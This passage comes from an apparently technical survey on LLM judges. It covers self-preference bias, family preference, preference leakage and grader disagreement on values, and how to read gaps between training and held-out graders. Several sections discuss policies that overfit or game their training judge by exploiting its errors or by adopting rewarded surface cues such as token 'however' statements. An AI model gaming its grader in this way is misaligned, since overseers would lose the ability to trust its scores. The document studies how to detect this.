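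The result reversed on the news summaries. GPT-4 favored its own inferior summaries with a probability of just under 50%, and other models' inferior summaries with a probability 18 to 23 points higher. GPT-5 labeled which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on its labels. It is still a good reason not to treat the 2024 study as settled evidence of self-preference.

The control also changes which judges look most biased. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often a judge chose its own answers than a panel of three strong models chose them. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, the excess was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 judge and only 2.1 for the one with 14 billion parameters, so they recommended large judges. But a judge that guesses will also show a large excess if its own answers are usually worse. If they deserve to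 win 8% of the time and the judge picks at random, it chooses them half the time, an excess of 42 points. Roytburg and colleagues' figures for the same family on AlpacaEval suggest that the smallest judge was guessing in this way.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Probability of favoring its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
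| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

Larger judges make the mistake less often, but a greater share of their remaining mistakes is real self-preference. A developer who picks a strong judge as the gold grader gets fewer errors overall, but those errors may depend more on which model wrote the answer.

After the control, all three judges still favored their own inferior answers by 9 to 12 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Of these tasks, TruthfulQA is the closest to testing a trained value, and the control removed less of the bias there than on mathematics or code. Roytburg and colleagues could use any model that had given an inferior answer as the comparison, apparently including models from the judge's own family. If so, the control also subtracts some family preference,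 and a judge with a low figure may still favor its family.

### Bias with objective criteria

Rubrics should leave less room for bias, especially if a program can check every criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on criteria such as whether an answer avoids commas and whether code passes a given test. They measured how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

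On the programming tests, most ratios were above 1. GPT-5's was 20, GPT-OSS-120B's was 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8. The ratios for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-235B were slightly below 1, but not reliably. On the simpler instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

GPT-5's ratio makes its errors sound more common than they were. It was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20 and can still be right nearly all the time. The ratio could also arise without favoritism. If GPT-5 misreads a task when writing the program, it will probably misread it again when judging the result. Pombal and colleagues tried to allow for this by grouping the programs by how often the 12 judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups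 that contained its failures. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty explains much of the effect for that judge.

HealthBench has no answer key, and its criteria include matters such as tone, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges from different families instead. After they adjusted for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 too many and the two larger models in its family 8.5 and 5.8 too many. However, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B each scored the other slightly too low, and the two Llama judges were less likely to overrate their own answers than those of unrelated models. A shared developer is therefore a reason to check for bias, but does not guarantee that bias exists.

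### The same answer before different judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided comparing different answers at all. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. The bias for an answer is

$$D = \text{average rank from the seven outside judges} - \text{rank from the author's own judge}.$$

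If the outside judges rank an answer fourth on average and its author ranks it second, $D$ is 2. Both rankings are of the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

All eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The study also measures the difference between a judge's score for its own answer and the outside judges' score, on a 0-to-5 scale, and how often the judge ranks its own answer above a competitor's. The table shows six of the eight judges.

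| Judge | Places moved up | Score difference | Own answer ranked above a competitor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Terra scored its own answers lower than the outside judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher. This can happen when a judge scores every model's answers strictly. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer first almost every time, but the outside judges also ranked it about second on average. Opus could therefore place itself only about one place higher than they did, so its measured bias of 0.97 places may understate how strongly it favors itself.

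Models seem to favor answers from a sibling in the same family nearly as much as their own. Judges from an answer's own family ranked it 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes the model that wrote the answer, but the main result, in which models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the seven other judges did, makes it possible to estimate the sibling's bias separately. If the model that wrote an answer ranks it $x$ places higher than other families do, and its sibling ranks it $y$ places higher, the family result gives $(x+y)/2 = 1.27$. One of the seven other judges is the sibling, so the main result gives $x - y/7 = 1.22$. Together these give roughly $x = 1.4$ and $y = 1.2$. On these questions, replacing a model with its sibling as judge would have removed little of the bias.

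The bias was about the same (1.26 places) when the judges ranked answers without the study's five criteria, so the criteria did not cause it. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients. The outside judges are only a reference, and physicians have not finished reviewing the answers. A model that gives sources more weight than other judges do will probably write well-sourced answers and rank them highly. This method counts that as self-preference even if physicians would agree with the model's ranking.

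Some models underrate their own work. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as practically equal. They measured how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when two other models had written the pair. Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. The same Claude model had favored its own programs in Pombal and colleagues' tests, so a judge that doesn't favor itself on one task may still do so on another.

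### Family preference alone

The most direct evidence on choosing a held-out judge comes from Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*. They used models from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) and never let a judge score its own answers. Every family judged every pairing of families on 194 prompts, with the answers shown in both orders, for 9,312 judgments.

They warn against an obvious way of measuring family preference. A Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 16 points more support than it gave the other families' answers, while a Yi judge gave Yi's answers no more than the others'. But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. To see why this matters, write the support that judge family $j$ gives to candidate family $c$ as

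$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc},$$

where $b_c$ is how good the candidate's answers are and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the judge's particular liking for them. Comparing candidates under one judge leaves in $b_c$. Comparing judges on one candidate removes it.

In the second comparison, Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a lift of 7.6 points. The lift was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts on a subset of the pairs to control for quality, and the family effect did not shrink. The two annotators had agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so their verdicts are too noisy to rule out small differences in quality.

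Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the judges' choice of winner in 55% of cases. Random guessing would change it at most 50% of the time, so some judges must have favored an answer for its position. The researchers counted reversed verdicts as ties, which keeps position from creating a false family preference but also makes a real one look smaller. Among pairs with stable verdicts, the lift was 21 points, although these pairs are not a random sample and overrepresent the more stable judges.

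A score increase of a few points can change decisions. When one judge on a panel came from the same model family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a panel with judges from all four families.

### What the judges respond to

Judges may favor their own family partly because its text is more familiar to them. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or word fragment) it reads, and text with high probabilities, or low perplexity, is easy for the model to predict. Awuni and colleagues' judges gave each token an average probability of about 50% in answers from their own family and about 25% in answers from other families. When the researchers controlled for this difference, the family effect shrank by 61%. They do not claim that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because familiar text may also be better. Pombal and colleagues found that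 self-preference was more strongly associated with self-recognition and length than with perplexity, so the explanation may differ between tasks.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and the same models rated the selections. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings, but this preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same ratings. The result fits the idea that judges respond to style, though a task without any prose differs greatly from ordinary grading.

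Chae and colleagues then told the judges whose selection they were rating, sometimes falsely. Whoever had made the selection, labeling it "your own selection" raised the average rating by about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale compared with labeling it "another language model". Compared with unlabeled ratings, the first label raised scores and the second lowered them. In an earlier study, Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labeled as their own on one dataset, but the swap had no clear effect on the other. In Ansari and colleagues' study, showing the models' real names slightly reduced the bias, by 0.09 places. Hiding the author is a sensible precaution against label effects, but most of the bias in that study was present even when names were hidden.

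Removing stylistic cues reduces the bias somewhat. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style before judging. The excess preference of the base Llama 3.1 8B model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Yang and colleagues instead had judges pick a separate winner for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

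The evidence that longer reasoning reduces the bias is weaker. The study with answer keys found that judges were less likely to favor their own wrong answers when they reasoned at length before the verdict. With Roytburg and colleagues' control, the effect was inconsistent, and some Qwen judges became more biased. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Dropping the criteria that judges disagreed about most also reduced the bias, but this could be risky for a value such as fairness if the disputed criteria are the important ones.

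### Preference leakage

A policy can resemble a judge's model family without belonging to it, because developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers before any training against a grader. *Preference Leakage* measures how much judges related to the stronger model overrate the fine-tuned one.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They then compared the resulting students in pairs, with the two teachers as judges. For each student, the leakage score takes the win rate from its own teacher, $w_{\text{own}}$, and the win rate from the other teacher, $w_{\text{other}}$, and computes

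$$\frac{w_{\text{own}} - \bar w}{\bar w}, \qquad \bar w = \frac{w_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{other}}}{2}.$$

The final score is the average for the two students. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, its score is 20%.

When GPT-4o and Gemini taught the Qwen students, the leakage score on Arena-Hard was 37.1%. If each student's win rate averaged 50% across the two judges, it would have won about 69% of the time when its own teacher judged and 31% when the other teacher did. Leakage increased with the share of training data that came from the teacher. The smallest students were the most affected, perhaps because they mostly picked up surface features such as format.

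For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was between −1.5% and 2.3%. The score measures how much the two teachers disagree about their students, so it could be close to zero because neither judge was biased or because both favor the same things. In the second case, each would be a poor held-out judge for a policy trained under the other, even though they come from different developers.

Leakage was worst on subjective questions and criteria, which is a concern for judging values. Outsiders also have trouble detecting it, because most developers don't disclose where their training data came from. But a developer running a held-out test knows which models generated its fine-tuning data and can exclude related models as judges.

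### When the bias cancels

If a Qwen judge gives a Qwen policy a constant bonus, the bonus cancels out of the change in the policy's score over training. But it still affects comparisons between the Qwen policy and a Llama policy, the kind of comparison that most self-preference studies make.

But the evidence on familiarity and style suggests that the bonus depends on how an answer reads, and training changes that. Let $f$ be how closely the policy's answers resemble the writing of the held-out judge's family, from 0 to 1, and let $\kappa$ be the credit the judge gives for full resemblance. If the judge's other specific errors stay the same, the change in its score is

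$$\Delta s_H = \Delta q + \Delta c + \kappa\,\Delta f,$$

where $q$ is quality and $c$ is the error that the graders share, as before. In the earlier invented example, the held-out judge's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.55. With $\kappa = 0.2$, an increase in resemblance from 0.3 to 0.8 would produce the whole rise without any improvement in the answers.

This could happen without widening the gap between the judges if the training judge belongs to the same family and rewards the same style. The opposite error is also possible. If a Qwen policy loses its Qwen-like style while training against a GPT judge, a held-out Qwen judge may score its answers lower even though they are as good as before. The gap would widen, and the policy would seem more overfitted than it is.

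Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting a judge's estimated bias from its scores when the new answers resemble those used for the estimate. Training changes the policy's answers, so an estimate made beforehand may be wrong by the end. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording how predictable each answer is to a judge, which a developer could do at every checkpoint. If the policy's answers become steadily more predictable to the held-out judge but not to judges from other families, part of that judge's rising score may be a reward for familiar style. Rewriting a sample of early and late answers in one common style and scoring them again would help estimate how large that part is.

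## How should a gap between graders on a value be read?

Two competent judges can disagree about whether an answer is fair even if neither favors its own model family and no policy has trained against either. A researcher needs to know how large that disagreement is before interpreting a gap that appears after training.

### Disagreement before any training

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of political even-handedness, a trait Anthropic trains Claude to show. The tested model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, and a grader checks whether its two answers are similar in depth, engagement and evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded six models' answers to 1,350 pairs of requests, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 graded smaller samples as a check.

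Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 94% of the time and with GPT-5 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed. Human raters in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. Chance alone would produce much of this agreement, because most pairs pass. The six models' even-handedness scores average about 90%, and two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$).

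Anthropic also correlated the overall scores that Sonnet 4.5 gave the models with those from the other two graders.

| Measure | Correlation with Opus 4.1 | Correlation with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | over 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Acknowledging opposing views | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Sonnet 4.5's grades were closer to those of the other Claude model than to GPT-5's on every measure. The largest difference in even-handedness was for Llama 4, which Sonnet 4.5 scored at 66%, by far the lowest score. Anthropic explains the difference in an appendix on GPT-5's grading of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but said only that the issue was complex, without doing what the user had asked. It also passed some pairs in which both sides got help but one got the more persuasive case. Claude failed both kinds of pair. The graders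 had the same instructions, and Anthropic suggests that they weighted parts of them differently.

If a developer had trained a policy against GPT-5 with these instructions, the policy could have learned to answer awkward requests with a bland remark about complexity, and a held-out Claude judge would have revealed a gap. The instructions ask for engagement with both requests, so Claude's verdict on bland remarks seems better. It is harder to say which grader is right about the unequal arguments, because somebody has to decide how much imbalance is too much.

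Judges disagree more when the standard is long and its principles conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check 5,000 answers from OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. The requests forced a choice between two values, such as doing a task as asked and giving sound business advice. Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers as breaking or possibly breaking the spec, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

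Claude looks like the strict judge here, but strictness explains less than half of its disagreement with o3. If Claude only had a lower threshold, it would flag everything o3 flagged plus another 12.6% of answers, and they would disagree only on that 12.6%. They actually disagreed on 32.5%. These figures imply that Claude alone flagged about 22.5% of answers and o3 alone about 10%. Gemini and o3 flagged almost the same share of answers but still disagreed on 23%.

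Zhang and colleagues trace most of the disagreements to different readings of the spec. One user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The answer listed other topics, and o3 passed it because nothing in it was false. Claude flagged it because leaving out established theories made it less accurate. On a request about how banks assess loans, Claude passed an answer that gave an educational example, while o3 flagged it for not advising the reader to consult a professional.

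The rule for combining such judges can greatly change the measured failure rate. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer.

### Lenses

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) measures different readings of a value. Models answer questions from an online forum and judge one another's answers against a "constitution", a list of criteria for a value such as kindness. A judge sees two unsigned answers, comments on each, then picks one or declares a tie. It sees every pair in both orders, and contradictory choices count as a tie.

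From these choices, Chang and colleagues estimate a list of numbers $v_j$ for each answering model, its disposition, and another list $u_i$ for each judge, its lens. Leaving ties aside, the odds that judge $i$ prefers model $j$'s answer to model $k$'s are

$$e^{\,u_i\cdot(v_j - v_k)}.$$

For example, suppose kindness has two aspects, warmth and practical help. One model is purely warm, with disposition (1, 0), and another is purely practical, with disposition (0, 1). A judge with the lens (1, 0.2) prefers the warm model 69% of the time, and a judge with the lens (0.2, 1) prefers it 31% of the time, even though neither judge has made a mistake.

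The method then combines the judges by trust. Let $T_{ij}$ be the share of judge $i$'s trust that goes to model $j$. The final scores $t$ satisfy

$$t_j = \sum_i t_i\,T_{ij},$$

so a judge counts for more if its own answers score well. Suppose model A gives itself 80% of its trust and model B gives A 40%. A simple average would give A 60%, but the formula gives it 67%, because A's opinion now counts twice as much as B's. A model that favors itself gains from its own votes and again from the extra weight that they earn it. The method assumes that kinder models are better judges of kindness. Chang and colleagues concede that this may not hold for every trait, and give plainspokenness as an example.

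They also had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge kindness in the roles of 20 historical figures. The lenses lined up along an axis from secular figures, such as Richard Feynman and Lenin, to religious ones, such as Pope Francis. All 20 judges were the same model with the same constitution, so differences in ability can hardly explain the pattern.

To compare models with people, Chang and colleagues asked seven humans, some of them co-authors, to judge about 50 scenarios each on eight kindness criteria. They measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences in how they divided their trust among eight models. The average distance was 0.3133 between two humans and 0.3130 between a human and a model, so they conclude that models approximate people about as well as people approximate one another.

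The human average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros it is about 0.37, so people were further from one another than from the models. This can happen even if the models are no better at judging kindness. Each person gave only about 400 verdicts, far fewer than each model, and random noise increases the measured distance between small samples. A judge with average tastes will also tend to be closer to each person than those people are to one another.

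### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models can score values differently even when they are trained on the same human comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, each built on Llama or Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward for every word in each model's vocabulary. The Llama models gave relatively high rewards to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma models to words about love and relationships. In earlier work that they cite, one developer trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama version variations of "Freedom".

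The difference extends to other values. For positive questions, Llama reward models ranked words about fairness and authority higher than Gemma reward models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. One-word answers differ greatly from ordinary conversations, but a small preference in a reward model could have a large effect on a policy trained against it.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both base models with the same data and settings. The gap was widest early in training, and training on a set of about 77,000 comparisons narrowed it but did not close it. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons from another collection to close most of the gap, and that still did not bring Qwen reward models into line with the other two. A pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, though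 the training method may have preserved more of the base model.

Eisenstein and colleagues' results support using a held-out grader from a separate pretraining run, but a grader less related to the training grader may also judge the policy by somewhat different values.

### Four readings of a gap

A gap after training has at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true at once.

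| Reading | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Different score scales | The gap disappears after rescaling each judge's scores on answers from outside training |
| Ambiguous specification | The judges also disagree about other models' answers, for reasons that cite different principles, and converge when a rewrite settles the disputed point |
| Biased or weaker held-out judge | Trusted labels for the trained policy's answers support the training judge |
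| Value overfitting | The gap grows during training, trusted labels support the held-out judge, and a policy trained on another judge doesn't earn the same extra credit from the first |

Differences in score scale are the easiest to correct. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, five judges scored the same models, and the researchers estimated each judge's leniency as a fixed offset. Without the offset, changing the judge shifted a model's estimated ability by the amount of that leniency. Including the offset nearly eliminated this bias. An offset would not reconcile Zhang and colleagues' judges, because each flagged answers that the others passed.

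Sometimes graders' scales can't be matched exactly. Anthropic's Claude grader used the probabilities of its possible verdicts, but those probabilities were not available for GPT-5, so Anthropic could not set the same confidence threshold for both.

The direction of the gap also matters. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) improved an agent's prompt using scores from one provider's judges, then had Claude Opus 4.8 re-score the results on 12 held-out tasks. The gain was 0.129 under Claude and 0.069 under the original judges. Fitting to the original judges can't explain a larger gain under an outside judge. One of the original judges was too strict in all ten of its disagreements with a human, which may have hidden part of the gain.

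Ambiguity is harder to establish, because a judge may waver over wording that leaves the meaning unchanged. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested changes in wording and changes in meaning separately. Four inexpensive judges read records of AI agents at work and decided whether each agent had followed written safety rules. The researchers reworded the rules by changing the syntax, substituting synonyms or moving the exceptions, and three annotators certified that the meaning was the same. These rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the rate at which a judge contradicts itself on an identical prompt. Switching from strict rules to lenient ones changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, so the judges respond to what the rules mean.

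Weng and colleagues called a case ambiguous if its human labels differed under a strict and a lenient standard. After a rewrite that kept the meaning, between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts were on unambiguous cases, where unclear rules can't explain the change. The share is probably higher in ordinary use, because half of the cases in the main sample were ambiguous, compared with about 10% in the benchmark they came from.

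A developer could test a held-out judge by having it regrade the trained policy's answers with a revised rubric. If the gap between graders changes when only the rubric's wording does, the judge is unreliable. If the gap changes only when a revision settles a disputed point, such as whether even-handedness requires equally persuasive essays, the specification was unclear.

Average scores may be steadier than single verdicts. Chang and colleagues had five models each write a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles. Each model's rating had a standard deviation of at most 16 points across the five versions, on a scale like that of chess ratings.

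### When the gold score falls

*Rubric Dropout* avoids many of these difficulties by interpreting only the direction in which each judge's score moves, not the size of the gap between them. Suppose the gold judge always scores 0.10 too low and gives 0.40, 0.50 and 0.45 at three checkpoints. Without the bias, the scores would be 0.50, 0.60 and 0.55, which still peak at the second checkpoint. A fixed bias shifts every score by the same amount, so it can't explain why the gold score fell while the proxy score rose in the paper's medical and science runs. A judge that uses a narrower range of scores flattens the curve but doesn't reverse its direction either.

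The argument doesn't rule out an ambiguous specification as the cause of the gap. If the training judge scores kindness as warmth and the gold judge scores it as practical help, a policy that becomes warmer and less practical will score higher with the first and lower with the second. This is a serious worry for values like kindness or fairness, but a small one for a medical criterion that requires a particular fact.

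The paper names another exception, a gold judge whose errors change along with the policy. It therefore also examines the criteria behind the gap and the answers themselves. At the end of the medical runs, the policy trained with dropout met 44% of the criteria about considering the patient's context, compared with 31% for the ordinary policy. The two were nearly equal on criteria about communication. This pattern, together with the ordinary policy's template-like answers, suggests that the content of those answers really did get worse, since new errors in the gold judge would not easily explain both findings.

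Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, shows that a judge's errors can indeed change with the system it judges. Li compared AI judges' verdicts on 35 coding agents with the results of running the code. Suppose a judge accepts a share $P$ of good answers and a share $F$ of bad ones from an old system, so that its power to tell them apart is $J = P - F$. If the true success rate changes by $D$, to a new rate $p$, the judged success rate changes by

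$$J D + \delta, \qquad \delta = p\,\Delta P + (1-p)\,\Delta F,$$

where $\Delta P$ and $\Delta F$ are the changes in the judge's two acceptance rates. If these rates stay the same, $\delta$ is zero and the judge understates the change but gets its direction right.

Suppose training raises the share of fair answers from 50% to 55%, and the held-out judge accepts 90% of fair answers and 20% of unfair ones. Its gold score should rise by 3.5 points. But if the new style of the answers lowers the judge's acceptance rate for fair answers to 80%, $\delta$ is −5.5 points and the gold score falls by 2 points, even though the policy has improved.

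In Li's main data, the errors tended to be in the opposite direction. The judges wrongly accepted failed code more often when it came from more capable agents, even on the same task. If trained policies behave similarly, a held-out judge will overstate their progress, and a falling gold score is more convincing evidence of harm. But none of Li's agents had trained against these judges, so this is only a guess about overoptimized policies.

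Li also found that one judge reversed the ranking of two customer-service agents. One agent scored nine points higher on the test's own reward, but the judge ranked it lower because of a procedural habit that the reward ignored. The reward depended on the final state of a database, while the judge had access to the company's written rules. The judge may therefore have applied those rules more fully than the reward did, in which case the gap would reflect a difference in grading standards.

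Correcting the judge with error rates from the old system's answers can increase the error. The correction divides the remaining error, $\delta$, by $J$. In the invented example, the judged change is 7 points too low before the correction, and the corrected success rate is 7.9 points too low. In Li's coding data, the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, partly because the correction also magnifies random noise.

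Asking the same judge several times does not reliably correct its errors. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a majority vote moves accuracy further from 50%, so it helps only when the judge is already right more than half the time. With three independent votes, a judge that is right 70% of the time on one kind of answer becomes right 78% of the time, and one that is right 40% of the time drops to 35%.

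A small set of trusted labels for the trained policy's own answers does help. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) first use one model's answers to learn a function $f$ that predicts a trusted label $Y$ from a cheap judge's score $S$. For each new model, they label a few answers and check whether the average of $Y - f(S)$ is zero. The function passed this check for a near-copy of the original model, a more expensive model and one with a different prompt. For a deliberately unhelpful model, the average was −0.31, so the judge overrated it.

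A shift of that size is easy to detect. If the individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.03, which is too large to detect a shift of 0.05 reliably. The trusted labels in this study came from GPT-5, so the test measured agreement with a stronger judge and depends on that judge's interpretation of the task.

### A crossed design

When a policy is trained on judge A and tested with judge B, a low score from B may mean that the policy has overfitted to A, or that B gives low scores to any trained policy. To find out which, a developer can train a second policy against B from the same starting point and score both policies with both judges.

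| Policy | Score from judge A | Score from judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trained on judge A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Trained on judge B | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The policies gain 0.30 and 0.28 with their own judges, or 0.29 on average. They gain 0.10 and 0.12 with the other judge, or 0.11 on average. So 0.11 of the average gain transfers, and the remaining 0.18 is specific to the judge used in training.

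The calculation works because it removes two nuisances. Write the gain of policy $p$ under judge $j$ as

$$g_{pj} = m + a_p + c_j + s\,[\,p \text{ trained on } j\,],$$

where $m$ is a common gain, $a_p$ allows one training run to have gone better than the other, $c_j$ allows one judge to be more generous to trained policies, and the bracket is 1 if its label is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$s = \frac{(g_{AA} + g_{BB}) - (g_{AB} + g_{BA})}{2} = \frac{0.58 - 0.22}{2} = 0.18,$$

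and both $a_p$ and $c_j$ cancel. The first policy alone would have given 0.20 and the second 0.16. The difference arises because judge A is slightly more generous to both.

When the judges' scores have different ranges, the formula fully cancels that difference only if both policies gain equally. Suppose neither policy has overfitted and judge B's gains are always half of judge A's. If both policies gain 0.30 under A, the formula correctly gives zero. If the policy trained on A gains 0.30 under A and the other gains 0.20, it gives 0.025. Rescaling the scores beforehand removes this false signal. Each training run should also be repeated at least once, because two runs of the same recipe can end with different scores, as they did in *Rubric Dropout*.

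A large judge-specific part still has two possible causes. Each policy may have exploited its judge's mistakes, or each may have learned its judge's interpretation of the value. In the second case, for example, one policy has become warm and the other practical, and each scores well with the judge that gives that quality more weight. To distinguish the two causes, a developer could settle the disputed point in the rubric and retrain both policies. If the 0.18 shrinks to 0.05, most of it came from the judges' different interpretations. If it hardly changes, and trusted labels don't support the higher scores either, overfitting is the better explanation.

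*QUBRIC* (2026) contains half of such a design. It trained the same starting policy on the same questions and rubrics with three different judges, then scored the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three policies were comparable in quality and much better than the starting policy. One of the training judges was also a Claude Sonnet model, so the result is mild evidence that its policy gained no advantage from a grader in the same model family. Scores from the other two training judges would have completed the design by showing whether each gave higher scores to the policy trained with it.

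### What a missing gap leaves open

Suppose instead that both trained policies score 0.80 with both judges. The judge-specific part is then zero, which could mean that the policies became fairer or that both learned something graders in general reward. In Anthropic's test, for example, the instructions for measuring opposing views tell the judge to look for statements with "however" and "although". A policy that added a weak "however" to every one-sided essay might score well with every judge given those instructions.

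Chang and colleagues tested an extreme version of shared taste. They instructed up to five copies of GPT-4.1 mini to put the word "plebeian" into their answers and to prefer answers that contained it. As they added more copies to the group of judges, the copies' kindness scores rose. Real judges favor features such as tidy headings or careful-sounding caveats without being instructed to.

Agreement among judges still carries some information. Chang and colleagues used their method to rank 15 models on graduate-level science questions without an answer key. The ranking scored about 0.77, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is the correct one. The judges knew some science, so their consensus leaned toward the truth. We can't check how far a consensus about kindness does the same, because there is no answer key for kindness.

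Even if the answers deserve their scores, the policy may not hold the value. One policy might treat both political sides equally whoever is grading, and another might do so only because equal treatment scores well. On most prompts, they would give the same answers and get the same scores from every judge. They would differ only on prompts where graders tend to mark down the fair answer, and there a panel of graders would score the second policy higher.

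## Are fresh human raters a gold standard?

A whole panel of AI judges might reward the same weak "however", so a natural next step is to ask fresh human raters, whose judgments played no part in training. Ideally they don't know which model wrote which answer, since a rater who knows which model is newer may expect it to be better.

New judgments from the original raters are a weaker check than judgments from fresh raters. Training has already fitted the policy to the original raters' habits, so they will probably like its outputs more than other people would.

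### New labelers and training snapshots

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test with new raters. About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI chose with a screening test, produced the training data for InstructGPT. A separate group from the same vendors took no screening test and produced no training data. The new group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, its starting model, at about the same rate as the training labelers did.

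Ouyang and colleagues also tested their reward models on new people by dividing the labelers into five groups, training on four and predicting the choices of the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers from the training groups and 69.6% by labelers from the group left out, so most of what they had learned carried over to new people. For comparison, two training labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Gao and colleagues' gold model came from the same project, so it probably matched a new labeler's choice only about 70% of the time.

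Ouyang and colleagues call their test with new labelers preliminary. They also say that InstructGPT follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than human values in general. Because the new labelers came from the same vendors as the original ones, the test can't show how far the result extends beyond similar people.

Bai and colleagues, whose split reward models gave an early sign of overfitting, also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a policy saved during training. A crowdworker chatted with two snapshots at once and picked the better reply at each turn. The reward model makes a prediction about these choices. If its score for the later snapshot is higher by $\Delta r$, that snapshot should win with probability

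$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta r}}.$$

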